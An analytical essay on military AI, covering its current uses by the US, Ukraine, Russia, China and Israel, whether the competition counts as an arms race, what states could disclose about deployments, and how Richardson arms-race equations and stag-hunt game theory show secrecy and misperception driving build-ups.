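# Arms-race pressure in military AI and the case for disclosing deployments

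## What military AI is, and what it means to disclose it

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any task, from logistics and intelligence analysis to choosing and attacking targets. Much of it does staff work, such as sorting drone footage, forecasting repairs or drafting reports. Some of it steers munitions, and a small part consists of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated.

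Armies have had such software for decades, but the large powers made it a priority only in 2017. According to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, the Pentagon set up Project Maven that year to bring machine learning into its work, China published a national AI plan, and Google released the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's general-purpose language models. Many governments now argue that they must adopt military AI because their rivals will. Adoption covers the whole process of buying, testing, training, reorganising and fielding. Deployment is the narrower step of putting one system into operational use.

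### What armed forces use it for

Logistics was an early use of military AI. In the late 1980s the United States developed the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), a program for planning the transport of people and supplies, and in the 1990s its planners used it in the war against Iraq. Militaries also use AI for intelligence analysis. According to the Belfer Center, Ukraine's forces used MetaConstellation, a tool from the American software company Palantir, during the liberation of Kherson to combine commercial satellite pictures with classified intelligence. This gave them current positions of Russian troops, which they then struck from long range.

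Decision support goes further and proposes what to do. The best-documented case is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes how it works. The platform takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals. Algorithms trained on millions of labelled images pick out objects, drawing yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. Another program recommends a weapon for each target. Palantir says in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026) that people still select and approve the targets. They may have to do so quickly, since the head of the US geospatial intelligence agency has said Maven can make 1,000 recommendations an hour, and one army corps reportedly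 does its targeting with about 20 people. If 20 people had to review 1,000 recommendations in an hour, each would have 72 seconds per target.

Target recognition can also run on board a drone or missile. According to the military analyst Oleksii Hetman in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the computer compares camera images with preloaded examples and adjusts the engines or control surfaces to fly at the match. Jamming the radio link between pilot and drone then no longer protects the target. In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry tested seven manufacturers' versions. In at least two of three attempts, each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres, and strike it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of the seven manufacturers passed, according to *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*.

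The Chinese army is a recent example of military interest in AI for cyber operations. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) summarises a report by two committees of the US House of Representatives. The committees cite procurement records in which the army sought servers able to run the Chinese civilian models DeepSeek and Qwen, for uses including "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" on training ranges. The records do not show the army using these models in real intrusions.

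Autonomous weapons are the hardest of these uses to define, because the definition depends largely on who picks the target. If a pilot points at one vehicle and the software only follows it, a person has made the selection. Some Russian designs seem to make the selection themselves. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, writes that Russia has drones and cruise missiles that navigate without satellites, and that some designs can also find, select and strike targets without an operator. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, says that after jamming, such a drone's standard program keeps it searching for a target while its fuel lasts, while another program has it strike anywhere. His account comes from the Financial Times, as cited in *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*.

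### How far adoption had gone by late 2026

What the public knows about a country's adoption of military AI depends a good deal on who reports it. American and Ukrainian officials announce figures, outsiders infer China's and Russia's adoption from documents and attacks, and journalists revealed Israel's systems.

The US military now uses Maven widely. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports a Pentagon official's count of about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, after the war with Iran had begun. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of that war, or about 340 a day. He was less satisfied with supply chains, where the department still struggles to connect its data. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Stanley as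 saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Chatbots are even more widely used. ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports* cites an official who put the number of users of the Pentagon's in-house service at 1.5 million by June 2026, out of a workforce of about 3.5 million. This growth fits a January 2026 strategy that calls for an "AI-first" force.

The American figures are plentiful but inconsistent. In March 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that Maven had more than 20,000 active users, less than half the official figure for January, perhaps because one count includes everyone with an account. The same article put the number of AI projects tied to weapons systems at more than 685, while KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports more than 300 projects under construction, of which congressional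 auditors surveyed ten in October. The Pentagon's own inventory of AI activities doesn't settle the count, because the same auditors, the GAO, found in 2022 that it left out classified ones.

Ukraine's ministry announced in September that hits from AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold since the start of the year and that its units used more than 70 models of AI-based systems against enemy targets. It gave no starting number, so the rise could mean dozens of hits or thousands. Ukrainian units are also testing SPECTR, which analyses battlefield data, predicts Russian moves and drafts options for commanders, according to Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone*.

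Most of the evidence about Russia comes from Ukrainians, who see what the drones do but also have good reason to stress the danger. UA.News' *The Russian attack on Kyiv claimed the lives of 10 people* (2026) reports that the drones now attacking the city rely mainly on autonomous guidance, because Ukrainian jamming has limited the use of satellite navigation and radio control. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, says in UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* that automatic recognition still makes a significant number of errors. Ukraine's deputy air force commander for air defence suspects that Russia also uses AI to plan its raids, but told reporters that the extent of Russian use is hard to judge.

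The Chinese army says little about particular systems, but many public documents describe its work on AI. Three researchers at Georgetown University read thousands of its procurement requests from the past three years, and The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* lists what they found: tests of AI for drone swarms, ship tracking, cyber defence, targeting and faked video. These requests show what the army wanted to try, not what its units field. The same limit applies to the 80-odd papers and patents in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), from which Reuters established that Chinese military researchers train their own systems on the outputs of American civilian models. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, used the army's own newspaper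 to examine who makes decisions. Articles affirming the commander's final say rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, by the count that UNIAN's *Китай хоче замінити генералів штучним інтелектом, і це рецепт катастрофи* relays, which is good evidence of doctrine but weak evidence of practice.

Public information is scarcest for Israel. Press investigations in 2023 and 2024 described the Israeli army's use of AI systems, including Gospel and Lavender, to generate targets in Gaza, but these reports are too old to show what Israel deploys now. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, notes that Israel has denied using AI to select targets without human involvement but has provided little information on how the systems work.

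Activists at the November 2026 UN talks in Geneva judged that the world's armed forces had used autonomous weapons in select cases but had not rolled them out widely, according to an Associated Press report that WFTV carried. The December attacks on Kyiv may since have made that judgement out of date.

### Why AI is harder to see than a tank

Military AI is mostly software, which makes it harder to observe than tanks that a satellite can photograph or missiles that an inspector can count. Two drones from the same production line can look identical even if only one needs a pilot throughout its flight. If the hardware allows it, an army can convert the piloted drone to work like the other by copying a file.

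Much of that software also starts out as a civilian product. Maven has used Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, and the Chinese army has tried out several commercial models on its internal networks. The Belfer Center points out that such general-purpose models let smaller states license what they could not afford to build. An army that uses them may also depend on a supplier with views of its own. By March 2026, for example, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk during a dispute over safety guardrails. Marijan warns that off-the-shelf tools may enter service without adequate tests for military conditions.

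Militaries also update AI systems quickly. Analysts whom Kryzhanivska cites think that Russia's daytime drone attacks serve partly to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks. A test result that a state publishes in spring may therefore describe software it no longer uses by autumn. States also can't fully disclose how some systems reach their outputs, because nobody can fully trace how a deep neural network, the kind of model behind most image recognition, produces a given output. The Red Cross made a related point in Geneva when it contrasted unpredictable autonomous weapons with a bullet, whose path people can foresee.

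### What a state can disclose, and to whom

Disclosure means a state's deliberate release of information about its military AI, to the public unless another audience is named. Concealment means keeping a system's existence, function or performance secret. Marijan distinguishes "internal transparency", which is whether a force's own operators understand their system, from external transparency. Only external transparency is disclosure, and an army may well have either without the other.

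A disclosure can range from a sentence of policy to the program itself. An invented system, TR-1, can serve as an example. It searches drone video for armoured vehicles and marks them for an operator, who decides whether to fire.

| Content | What the state would release about TR-1 | What outsiders would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | "A person approves every attack." | The rule, but not whether any system exists |
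| Existence | The army has a system called TR-1. | Something to ask about |
| Function | It marks armoured vehicles in drone video and cannot fire. | Where the human decision sits |
| Test results | It finds 92 of 100 armoured vehicles in clear weather and 61 in fog, and wrongly marks 3 of 100 civilian lorries. | How well it works, and when it fails |
| Use and incidents | Two brigades have flown it since March. In June an operator approved a strike on a tractor that it had marked. | What happens outside the test range |
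| Technical detail | The model, its training images and the heat patterns it relies on. | Enough to check it, copy it or fool it |

Even within a level, the effect of disclosing test results depends heavily on which details are included. Suppose TR-1 watches a road in clear weather on which 100 armoured vehicles and 10,000 lorries pass. It correctly marks 92 armoured vehicles and wrongly marks 300 lorries, so about three marks in four are false. A state that released only the 92 per cent figure would be telling the truth but would mislead nearly everyone about how reliable the marks are. Releasing the figure for fog would give legislators a reason to ask for better sensors, but it would also give an enemy a reason to move in fog.

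The effect of a disclosure depends on who receives it as well as what it contains. Ukraine told the public how its drone test worked. US law requires the Pentagon to report certain waivers of its autonomous-weapons rules to Congress. Ukraine has also opened a database with more than 6 million detections of tanks, drones and other objects to up to 12 British companies, under terms set out in the Ministry of Defence's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms*. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*, explains that the companies train their models inside Ukraine's protected system and the data never leaves it. The precedents for disclosure to rivals are mostly nuclear. Some states have exchanged or published the numbers of their warheads and delivery systems. Anything a state tells the public also reaches its rivals,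 while a closed briefing to a legislature or a rival does not inform the public.

Leaks, boasts, deliberate ambiguity and incidental traces all resemble disclosure but fall short of it. A leak happens without the state's consent, as when the public learned that the Pentagon had decided to make Maven a permanent programme because Reuters saw an internal letter. A boast is deliberate, but its author picks the figure for effect and leaves out what a listener would need to judge it. Ukraine's September announcement is part boast and part disclosure, since it claims a tenfold rise from an unknown base but also gives a test's distances, pass mark and single failure. Under deliberate ambiguity, a state chooses to leave others guessing. Israel comes close to this by saying little about its targeting systems, though outsiders can't tell whether its silence is strategy or habit. Traces are documents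 such as the Chinese procurement requests, which an army publishes to find suppliers and foreign researchers read to learn about its use of AI.

Two questions remain. Can a state avoid adopting military AI while its rivals adopt it? And should a state disclose the military AI it deploys?

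## Whether the competition in military AI is an arms race

Politicians and researchers often call the competition in military AI an arms race, but they draw opposite conclusions from it. AI and robotics researchers used the phrase in a 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons. In 2018 Michael Griffin, then a senior Pentagon official, used it while asking for more American investment in AI, though he added that the United States was not yet in such a race. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, quotes both and argues that the phrase misdescribes what states are doing. If he is right, the history of battleships and missiles is less relevant to military AI than the phrase implies.

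### What makes a build-up an arms race

In *Arms Races*, the American political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958) gave an early definition of an arms race as a progressive and competitive peacetime build-up by two states or coalitions, arising from conflicting purposes or mutual fear. The two sides may add more weapons or better ones, but each must set its forces by reference to the other's, which separates a race from ordinary modernisation. Huntington did not count the growth of the US Navy in the 1880s and 1890s, which was apparently not a response to any other power, or a state arming to help an industry or reduce unemployment.

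An army is modernising if it buys AI software to plan transport better than clerks do, but it has started to race if it buys that software a year early because a rival has it. Outsiders see the same purchase in both cases. Ioannis Nioutsikos, who studies the rivalry between Greece and Turkey, argues that motive is the main factor that turns mutual build-ups into arms races, and that researchers have great difficulty capturing it.

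Huntington confined arms races to peacetime, so his definition excludes Ukraine and Russia, two of the most active users of military AI, which are fielding AI-guided drones against each other in a war. He also thought that a "general" arms race among many states was a fallacy, because it was really a sum of two-state rivalries. That leaves the United States and China as the main candidates. Huntington also held that governments must be well informed about each other's forces to match them, and even these two may not be. The Pentagon can't match a Chinese targeting program that it doesn't know about, though it can respond to one that it only assumes exists.

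Huntington set no minimum speed for an arms race, but Michael Wallace did in 1979, and Scharre uses Wallace's definition. It requires two or more states of roughly comparable strength, with closely linked defence policies, to be increasing their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, and to be doing so because of each other rather than for domestic reasons. By Wallace's reckoning, military budgets normally grew by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, while in an arms race they grew by more than 10 per cent and sometimes by 20 to 25. A budget doubles in about 16 years at 4.5 per cent growth, in seven at 10 per cent and in three at 25 per cent. Other scholars use different thresholds or none.

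### Scharre's case against the label

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, gave two reasons in 2021 for denying that there was an AI arms race. One was that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the combustion engine, so a country that adopts it is not necessarily arming. The other was that armed forces spent little on it. Bloomberg Government had counted $5 billion of AI-related research and development in the US defence budget for fiscal 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the total. Companies invested far more, but mostly not in weapons. Scharre granted that the United States and China arguably met Wallace's other conditions.

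James Lewis of the think tank CEPA also rejects the label "arms race." He writes that AI is a software tool that companies develop for profit, and that nobody can measure who is ahead the way navies once did by counting battleships. He adds that nobody spoke of an "internet arms race" 25 years ago.

The fact that AI is a general-purpose technology doesn't rule out an arms race. Steam power was general-purpose too, and Britain and France still raced to build steam warships in the 1850s. Similarly, states can't have an arms race in AI as a whole, but they could have one in AI-guided drones or targeting software. Whether the military competition is an arms race therefore depends mostly on the spending figures.

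Scharre held to his view in an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025. He put AI at about 1 per cent of the US defence budget, which he said made it "not even a priority", and described the United States and China as being in an "adoption competition". He reasoned that both countries have access to roughly the same AI. If one country's laboratories lead by six to twelve months but its armed forces are five or ten years behind the frontier, the laboratories' lead matters much less than how well the armed forces reorganise to use the AI they get. The lag may be shorter than he thought, at least for office work, given how many of the Pentagon's staff now use its in-house chatbot service, but that is still consistent with an adoption competition.

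### The spending test

The 1 per cent figure is older than the interview, since Scharre credited it to work that Bloomberg did "a couple years ago". It may date from about 2023, or it may be the fiscal 2020 estimate rounded up. Neither figure covers China, or the United States in fiscal 2026 or 2027. They support the answer that Scharre gave for the United States in 2021, but they don't show whether it still holds in 2026.

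Anyone making a new count would also have to decide what to measure. Wallace measured the growth of whole military budgets, which spending on a young technology can hardly affect. If a state has a military budget of $700 billion, including $5 billion for AI, ordinary growth of 5 per cent adds $35 billion in a year, but Wallace's threshold of 10 per cent requires an increase of $70 billion. For AI alone to make up the difference, spending on it would have to rise from $5 billion to about $40 billion in a single year. The state could triple its AI spending and still be well below the threshold.

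It seems fairer to apply Wallace's growth rates to AI spending alone. The table projects AI spending from $5 billion in fiscal 2020 at three growth rates, in 2020 dollars.

| Growth per year | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% (ordinary) | $6.5 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 10% (Wallace's threshold) | $8.9 billion | $9.7 billion |
| 25% (top of his range) | $19.1 billion | $23.8 billion |

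On this looser test, American spending has grown at the pace of an arms race if the same kind of research and development exceeds about $9 billion in fiscal 2026. However, fast growth is easier from a small base, and the competition would still not be an arms race unless China built up in response.

Any such count must separate drones from AI. Scharre told Rodriguez that Ukraine's front lines had tens of thousands of drones, most of them under remote control, so a country can buy many drones without buying much AI. Suppose an army buys 100,000 drones at $10,000 each and adds a $500 guidance module to every one. It might record the total of $1.05 billion as spending on autonomous systems, but only $50 million of that, about 5 per cent, went on AI. If it later installs better software on the drones, its AI improves while its drone budget stays flat. According to Scharre, the Pentagon itself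 doesn't have a good answer to how much it spends on AI.

### Racing without a bigger budget

Huntington would not have used military budgets to decide whether a competition is an arms race. He separated quantitative races, in which states add more of the same weapons, from qualitative races, in which they replace old weapons with new kinds. A quantitative race takes money and people from civilian life, while a qualitative race mostly moves money from old weapons to new ones. Huntington held that a qualitative race does not normally raise military budgets.

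His best case is the naval rivalry between Britain and France. In 1852 Britain had 73 sailing ships of the line to France's 45. France then concentrated on steam, and by 1858 each navy had 29 steam ships of the line. In May 1861 France had 15 ironclads built or under construction, while Britain had only seven. By 1866 Britain led again, with 19 to 13. This was plainly a race, yet British naval spending fell from about £12.8 million in 1859 to under £11 million in 1867. It fell again, by about 9 per cent, between 1903–04 and 1908–09, while Britain was introducing the Dreadnought, an all-big-gun battleship that made earlier ones obsolete and gave Germany a chance to catch up. Budget growth alone would not have revealed either contest in those years.

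Military AI resembles the ironclads more than the mass armies of 1914, because the main question is how soon new systems should replace old ones. Huntington allowed an exception for states that keep their old forces alongside the new, because their costs do rise. That may well happen with AI, since armed forces are adding it to the aircraft and crews they already have.

Scharre himself accepts a looser sense of the term. Biologists speak of arms races between predators and prey that adapt to each other, and he warns of a similar "arms race in speed" between armies. If one side automates its decisions and reacts faster, the other may feel it has to do the same, even if neither trusts the machines. Suppose two armies each take ten minutes to approve a strike. One cuts this to five, the other matches it, and they carry on until both take one minute. Neither has gained an advantage, and both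 now have a tenth of the time to notice a mistake. They may even have saved money, since fewer people check each strike. Scharre compares this to high-frequency trading, where algorithms have set off sudden crashes. Nobody has the authority to halt a war the way regulators can halt a stock market during a crash.

It is less clear that such a race has begun. Adoption is fast, as the growth in Maven's users suggests, but a race also requires each side to respond to the other. The evidence for that is mostly officials' statements. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered the integration of AI into a variety of military systems, arguing that military AI will be a race and that "speed wins". This is good evidence of an American competitive motive but not of a Chinese one. The contest between the two countries could be a qualitative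 race in Huntington's sense, but the evidence does not show that each is reacting to what the other fields.

Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", which describes a situation where one state's efforts to protect itself make another state less safe. Such a dilemma can arise at any level of military spending. For example, fear of French work on poison gas helped to spur Germany's interest in chemical weapons before it used them in the First World War. Gas then added to the suffering of soldiers on both sides without giving either a significant advantage. But the political scientist Charles Glaser, whom Scharre cites, argues that arming can be rational even when a rival will arm in response, and a less secure adversary may be easier to deter.

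### Whether calling it a race makes it one

Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, think that calling the competition an arms race can help turn it into one. Officials declare a race and speed up investment. The rival takes this as a sign of hostile intent and speeds up its own investment. Each round then looks like proof that the race was real all along.

Mistaken beliefs about a rival have contributed to arms buildups before. In 1909 Britain authorised four extra Dreadnoughts because it wrongly suspected that Germany was building more than it had announced. In 1956 exaggerated reports of Soviet aircraft production helped persuade the US Congress to give the Air Force another $900 million. Huntington uses both cases to show how hard it is to get accurate information about a rival.

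Those beliefs, however, were about particular ships and aircraft, and showing that the word "race" has the same effect is harder. Arbel and Tokson document the American half of their argument well. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race" and used it to argue for fewer regulations, while Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of AI that imperfectly follows human intentions. But they offer no such evidence that these statements led China to speed up. Chinese planners may care much more about what the United States fields than about what it calls the contest, and American officials may talk of a race partly because they have seen what China is trying to buy.

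Arms-race language probably has more effect at home. Lewis observes that people usually declare an arms race to press for more spending, criticise whoever is in office or demand measures against some risk. Scharre advised governments to avoid the phrase because it might tempt other states to take shortcuts in testing. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*, feared that the phrase would make the United States less willing to share data and software for common problems such as pandemics. By the same logic, a government that believes it is in a race may see any disclosure about its military AI as help to a rival.

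Playing down the competition also has risks. In 2019, Pascal and Hwang expected AI to bring only incremental improvements to existing weapons and battlefield awareness for the foreseeable future. That forecast was reasonable then, but it now looks less reliable given the role the Pentagon says Maven played in the war with Iran.

### Whether arms races lead to war

Researchers have argued since the 1970s about whether arms races make war more likely. Wallace reported in 1979 that disputes between states in an arms race nearly always became wars. Critics replied that his measure could count one-sided build-ups as arms races, and that he had split the two world wars into many separate cases. Paul Diehl recounted the cases in 1983 and found no clear connection. In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Sample tried to settle the question with measures that Diehl and another scholar had developed.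 The table gives the main counts, including one of Sample's several tests.

| Study | Disputes with an arms race that became wars | Disputes without one that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Sample's result is the most believable of these, but all three studies looked only at disputes, which could hide a benefit of arming. Suppose that 20 pairs of rivals race and 20 do not. Arming frightens most of the racing pairs into caution, so only five of them have a dispute, and three of those disputes become wars. Among the other pairs, 15 have a dispute, and five of those become wars. Racing looks dangerous if researchers count disputes, since 60 per cent of the racers' disputes end in war, against 33 per cent of the others'. But it looks safer if they count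 all the pairs, because 15 per cent of the racing pairs go to war, against 25 per cent of the others.

Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, designed their study to avoid this problem. They identified arms races between strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. They found 71 races, and peacesciencer's *Conventional Arms Races During Periods of Rivalry* lists the countries and years. Rivals who raced had more disputes and more wars, although deterrence would predict fewer disputes. Since hostility might cause both the arming and the fighting, they also used a statistical model that separates the outbreak of a dispute from its escalation to war. Arms races were still associated with more disputes and more wars, with no sign of deterrence.

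This is decent evidence against the maxim that whoever wants peace should prepare for war. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the 71 races were conventional build-ups, and a software contest that barely changed defence budgets might not have been listed.

Huntington expected qualitative races to be safer than quantitative ones. He argued that each new weapon gives both sides a fresh start, so neither builds up a lasting lead, and that the public carries less of the burden. He also thought the danger was greatest early in a race. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted his essay in 1987, its editor added the outcome of each race on his list. The five that ended in a world war had all lasted seven years or less, but four of them ended in the same war, so they are not five independent tests.

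Relative strength is also harder to judge in AI than it was in the naval races. Britain and France could count each other's ironclads and see roughly where they stood, but Scharre told Rodriguez that it is very hard to know whose swarming algorithm is better without fighting. Two states could therefore each believe they are ahead, and he thinks such disagreements about relative strength are one way wars start.

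## Classic arms-race models applied to AI

When two states each arm according to what they think the other has, the outcome depends on how strongly each reacts and how accurately each can judge the other's weapons. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, expressed this idea in a pair of equations. He began to describe the causes of war mathematically while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War, but his model reached a wide audience only in 1960, after his death. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) compares the model's place in the study of arms races to that of supply and demand in economics.

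### Richardson's equations

The equations describe how fast the arms of two countries change:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The first country's level of arms is x, the second's is y, and t is time, so dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which these levels change. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. If k is 0.5, each unit the second country holds leads the first to add half a unit a year. The coefficients a and b measure what Richardson called fatigue, which is how much the expense of a country's existing arms slows further arming. The constants g and h measure grievance, or how fast each country would start to arm even if its rival had no arms.

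The build-up settles only if ab exceeds kl. If the first country gains one extra unit of arms, the second eventually adds l/b units in reply. The first then adds k/a units for each of those, or kl/ab units in all. If kl/ab is below 1, each round of replies is smaller than the last and the build-up settles, but if it is above 1, each round is larger and the arms keep growing. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) describes ab as the two countries' economic self-restraint and kl as their mutual fear.

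Suppose that a and b are both 1, k and l are both 0.5, and g and h are both 2. Then ab is 1 and kl is 0.25, so the build-up settles. Two unarmed countries each start by adding 2 units a year. Once both have 2 units, the rival's arms add 1 a year to each country's growth, fatigue subtracts 2 and grievance adds 2, which leaves growth of 1. At 4 units, the rival's arms add 2, fatigue subtracts 4 and grievance adds 2, so growth stops. Countries that start above 4 come back down to it. If k and l were 1.2 instead, each side would grow by 2.8 units a year at a level of 4 and by 4 units a year at a level of 10, and in the model the build-up would never stop.

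Richardson thought that such runaway growth in arms could lead to war. Smith points out that it could also lead to bankruptcy, and that a stable level of arms is not the same as a stable peace. The model does not include the decision to attack.

### How secrecy enters the model

A country can react only to the arms it believes its rival has. Suppose both countries in the example hide their forces, and each overestimates the other by half. When the rival has y, each country believes it has 1.5y and reacts with 0.5 × 1.5y, or 0.75y. The effective values of k and l are therefore both 0.75. The two sides now settle at 8 instead of 4, although neither has become more hostile or richer.

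| What each side thinks the other has | Effective k and l | Level at which each side settles |
|---|---|---|
| Half the true amount | 0.25 | 2.67 |
| The true amount | 0.5 | 4 |
| 1.5 times the true amount | 0.75 | 8 |
| 1.8 times the true amount | 0.9 | 20 |
| Twice the true amount | 1 | None, since arms grow without limit |

A mistake by one country is enough to raise both countries' arms levels. If only the first country overestimates its rival's arms by half, it settles at 5.6 and the second at 4.8. The second country correctly sees that its rival has more arms than before, and it arms in response.

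Disclosure can also increase arms if countries have underestimated each other. If each country sees only half of what the other has, both settle at 2.67, and full disclosure would then push them up to 4. In this model, openness therefore calms a build-up only when it corrects an overestimate. The British scare of 1909 and the American scare of 1956 were overestimates, but a country can conceal strength as easily as weakness.

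Even unbiased errors raise the average level of arms. Suppose each country is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate the other's arms by half, independently of the other's error. They settle at 8 when both overestimate, at 2.67 when both underestimate, and at about 4.3 and 3.1 when they err in opposite directions. The average is about 4.5, compared with the 4 they would reach with accurate information, because arms rise more when both overestimate than they fall when both underestimate.

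A fixed overestimate of a rival's arms can't make the build-up grow without limit, but a proportional one can. If each country wrongly believes the other has a secret system worth one unit of arms, they settle at 5 units instead of 4. Proportional overestimates are easy to make with military AI, because an analyst who can't tell which of a rival's drones choose their own targets may assume that all of them do.

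Secrecy could also slow reactions. Faria and Martynyuk study a version of the model in which each country reacts to the arms both sides had some time ago, because intelligence, parliamentary debate and factory construction take time. If the delay exceeds a critical length, arms levels oscillate instead of settling. Their formula puts this limit at about 1.05 years with the example's coefficients, and at about 0.90 years with the effective coefficients of 0.75. Hill's 1978 calculation had made the limit three times too long.

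Faria and Martynyuk conclude that beyond a certain reaction time peace is impossible even if both sides want it. That is too strong a conclusion to draw from equations that contain only arms levels. The result also depends on each country reacting late to its own arms. If fatigue takes effect immediately and only news about the rival is delayed, the build-up settles however long the delay, provided ab exceeds kl. The danger in this model therefore comes from slow budgeting rather than from slow intelligence alone. A defence ministry that can copy a new targeting program to every unit in a week, but learns what it cost only at the end of the fiscal year, may be closer to the unstable case.

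A third country can upset the balance even without secrecy. If it has the same coefficients as the other two, each country reacts to two rivals, whose combined push of 0.5 + 0.5 cancels its fatigue of 1, so grievance raises its arms by 2 units a year indefinitely. Any two of the three would reach a stable level by themselves. Even if a race among many states is merely a sum of two-state rivalries, as Huntington thought, that sum can be unstable in Richardson's model when each rivalry is stable. This is a reason for caution about treating the United States and China as a closed pair while Russia fields AI-guided drones.

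### How well the equations fit

The evidence for Richardson's model is thin. He tested it on the military spending of the two European alliances between 1908 and 1914 and took the exponential growth he found as support. But spending can also grow exponentially because of domestic pressures, or because both countries are responding to a third. Smith reports that most surveys of the later research found only limited evidence of stable equations of this type.

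India and Pakistan were the best case for such models. *Lewis F Richardson*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, mentions them as a pair whose military spending the models describe well. Smith adds that the pattern held from 1962 to 1997 and then seems to have broken down, at about the time both countries became nuclear powers. A new kind of weapon apparently changed how they reacted to each other, so values of k and l estimated from past tank and aircraft budgets may not apply to AI.

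Researchers still find the equations useful for organising the problem. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses two coupled equations from the same family to model a contest between AI attack and AI defence in finance. In that model, a boundary separates the starting points that lead to containment from those that lead to runaway growth. Using the equations this way seems right for military AI too. The calculations above use invented numbers and show how misperception works if states react roughly as Richardson supposed.

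### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Richardson called his equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Game theory models what they would do if they did stop to think. Two states each choose whether to race to deploy military AI or show restraint, and a payoff measures how good each outcome is for a state. Suppose each state gets 3 if both show restraint and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. In each cell of the table, the first number is the state's payoff and the second is its rival's.

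| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival shows restraint | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State shows restraint | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| State races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A state that races gets 4 points instead of 3 if its rival shows restraint, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival races. Both states therefore race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both showed restraint. Trust doesn't help, because a state that is certain its rival will show restraint still gains by racing.

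If a hastily deployed system might fire on the wrong target or start a fight that nobody ordered, and this risk cuts the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5, the game becomes a stag hunt. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, while any of them can leave to chase a less valuable rabbit.

| Stag hunt | Rival shows restraint | Rival races |
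|---|---|---|
| State shows restraint | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| State races | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

The best choice now depends on what the state expects its rival to do. If the rival will show restraint with probability p, restraint is worth 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p, on average, and racing is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 0.5p. Restraint is therefore better when p is above two thirds. At 80 per cent confidence, restraint is worth 2.6 and racing 2.4. At 50 per cent, restraint is worth 2 and racing 2.25, so the state races out of fear, even though it would most prefer that both show restraint.

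*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes the common argument that a destructive AI arms race benefits nobody, so all sides would be rational to work together against the riskiest military uses. The premise is true in both tables, since 2 is less than 3, but the conclusion follows only in the stag hunt, and only when each state is confident enough that the other will cooperate.

The effect of accident risk also depends on which payoff it lowers. If racing by both falls to 0.5 while racing alone stays at 4, fear of a mutual race is not enough to ensure restraint. The game is then Chicken, in which each state wants to race as long as the other gives way. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains that each side then tries to convince the other that it will stand firm. This is unlikely to encourage careful testing. More realistically, accident risk lowers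 both payoffs. With racing alone at 2.5 and racing by both at 1.5, restraint is the better choice for a state that thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to show restraint too. If racing by both then falls below 1, restraint is best whatever the rival does. Models in which states choose how much safety to give up for speed cover these risks in more detail.

Jervis lists several other conditions that make cooperation likelier. The most relevant to AI is that a state loses less when its rival cheats. In the stag hunt, if the payoff for holding back alone rises from 1 to 1.5, the confidence a state needs that its rival will also hold back drops from two thirds to one half. A state that would lose little by waiting doesn't have to race at the first ambiguous sign. A state can license or copy an AI model quickly, which limits the harm from falling behind, but its army may take years to reorganise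 around the model, and in that case the harm is greater.

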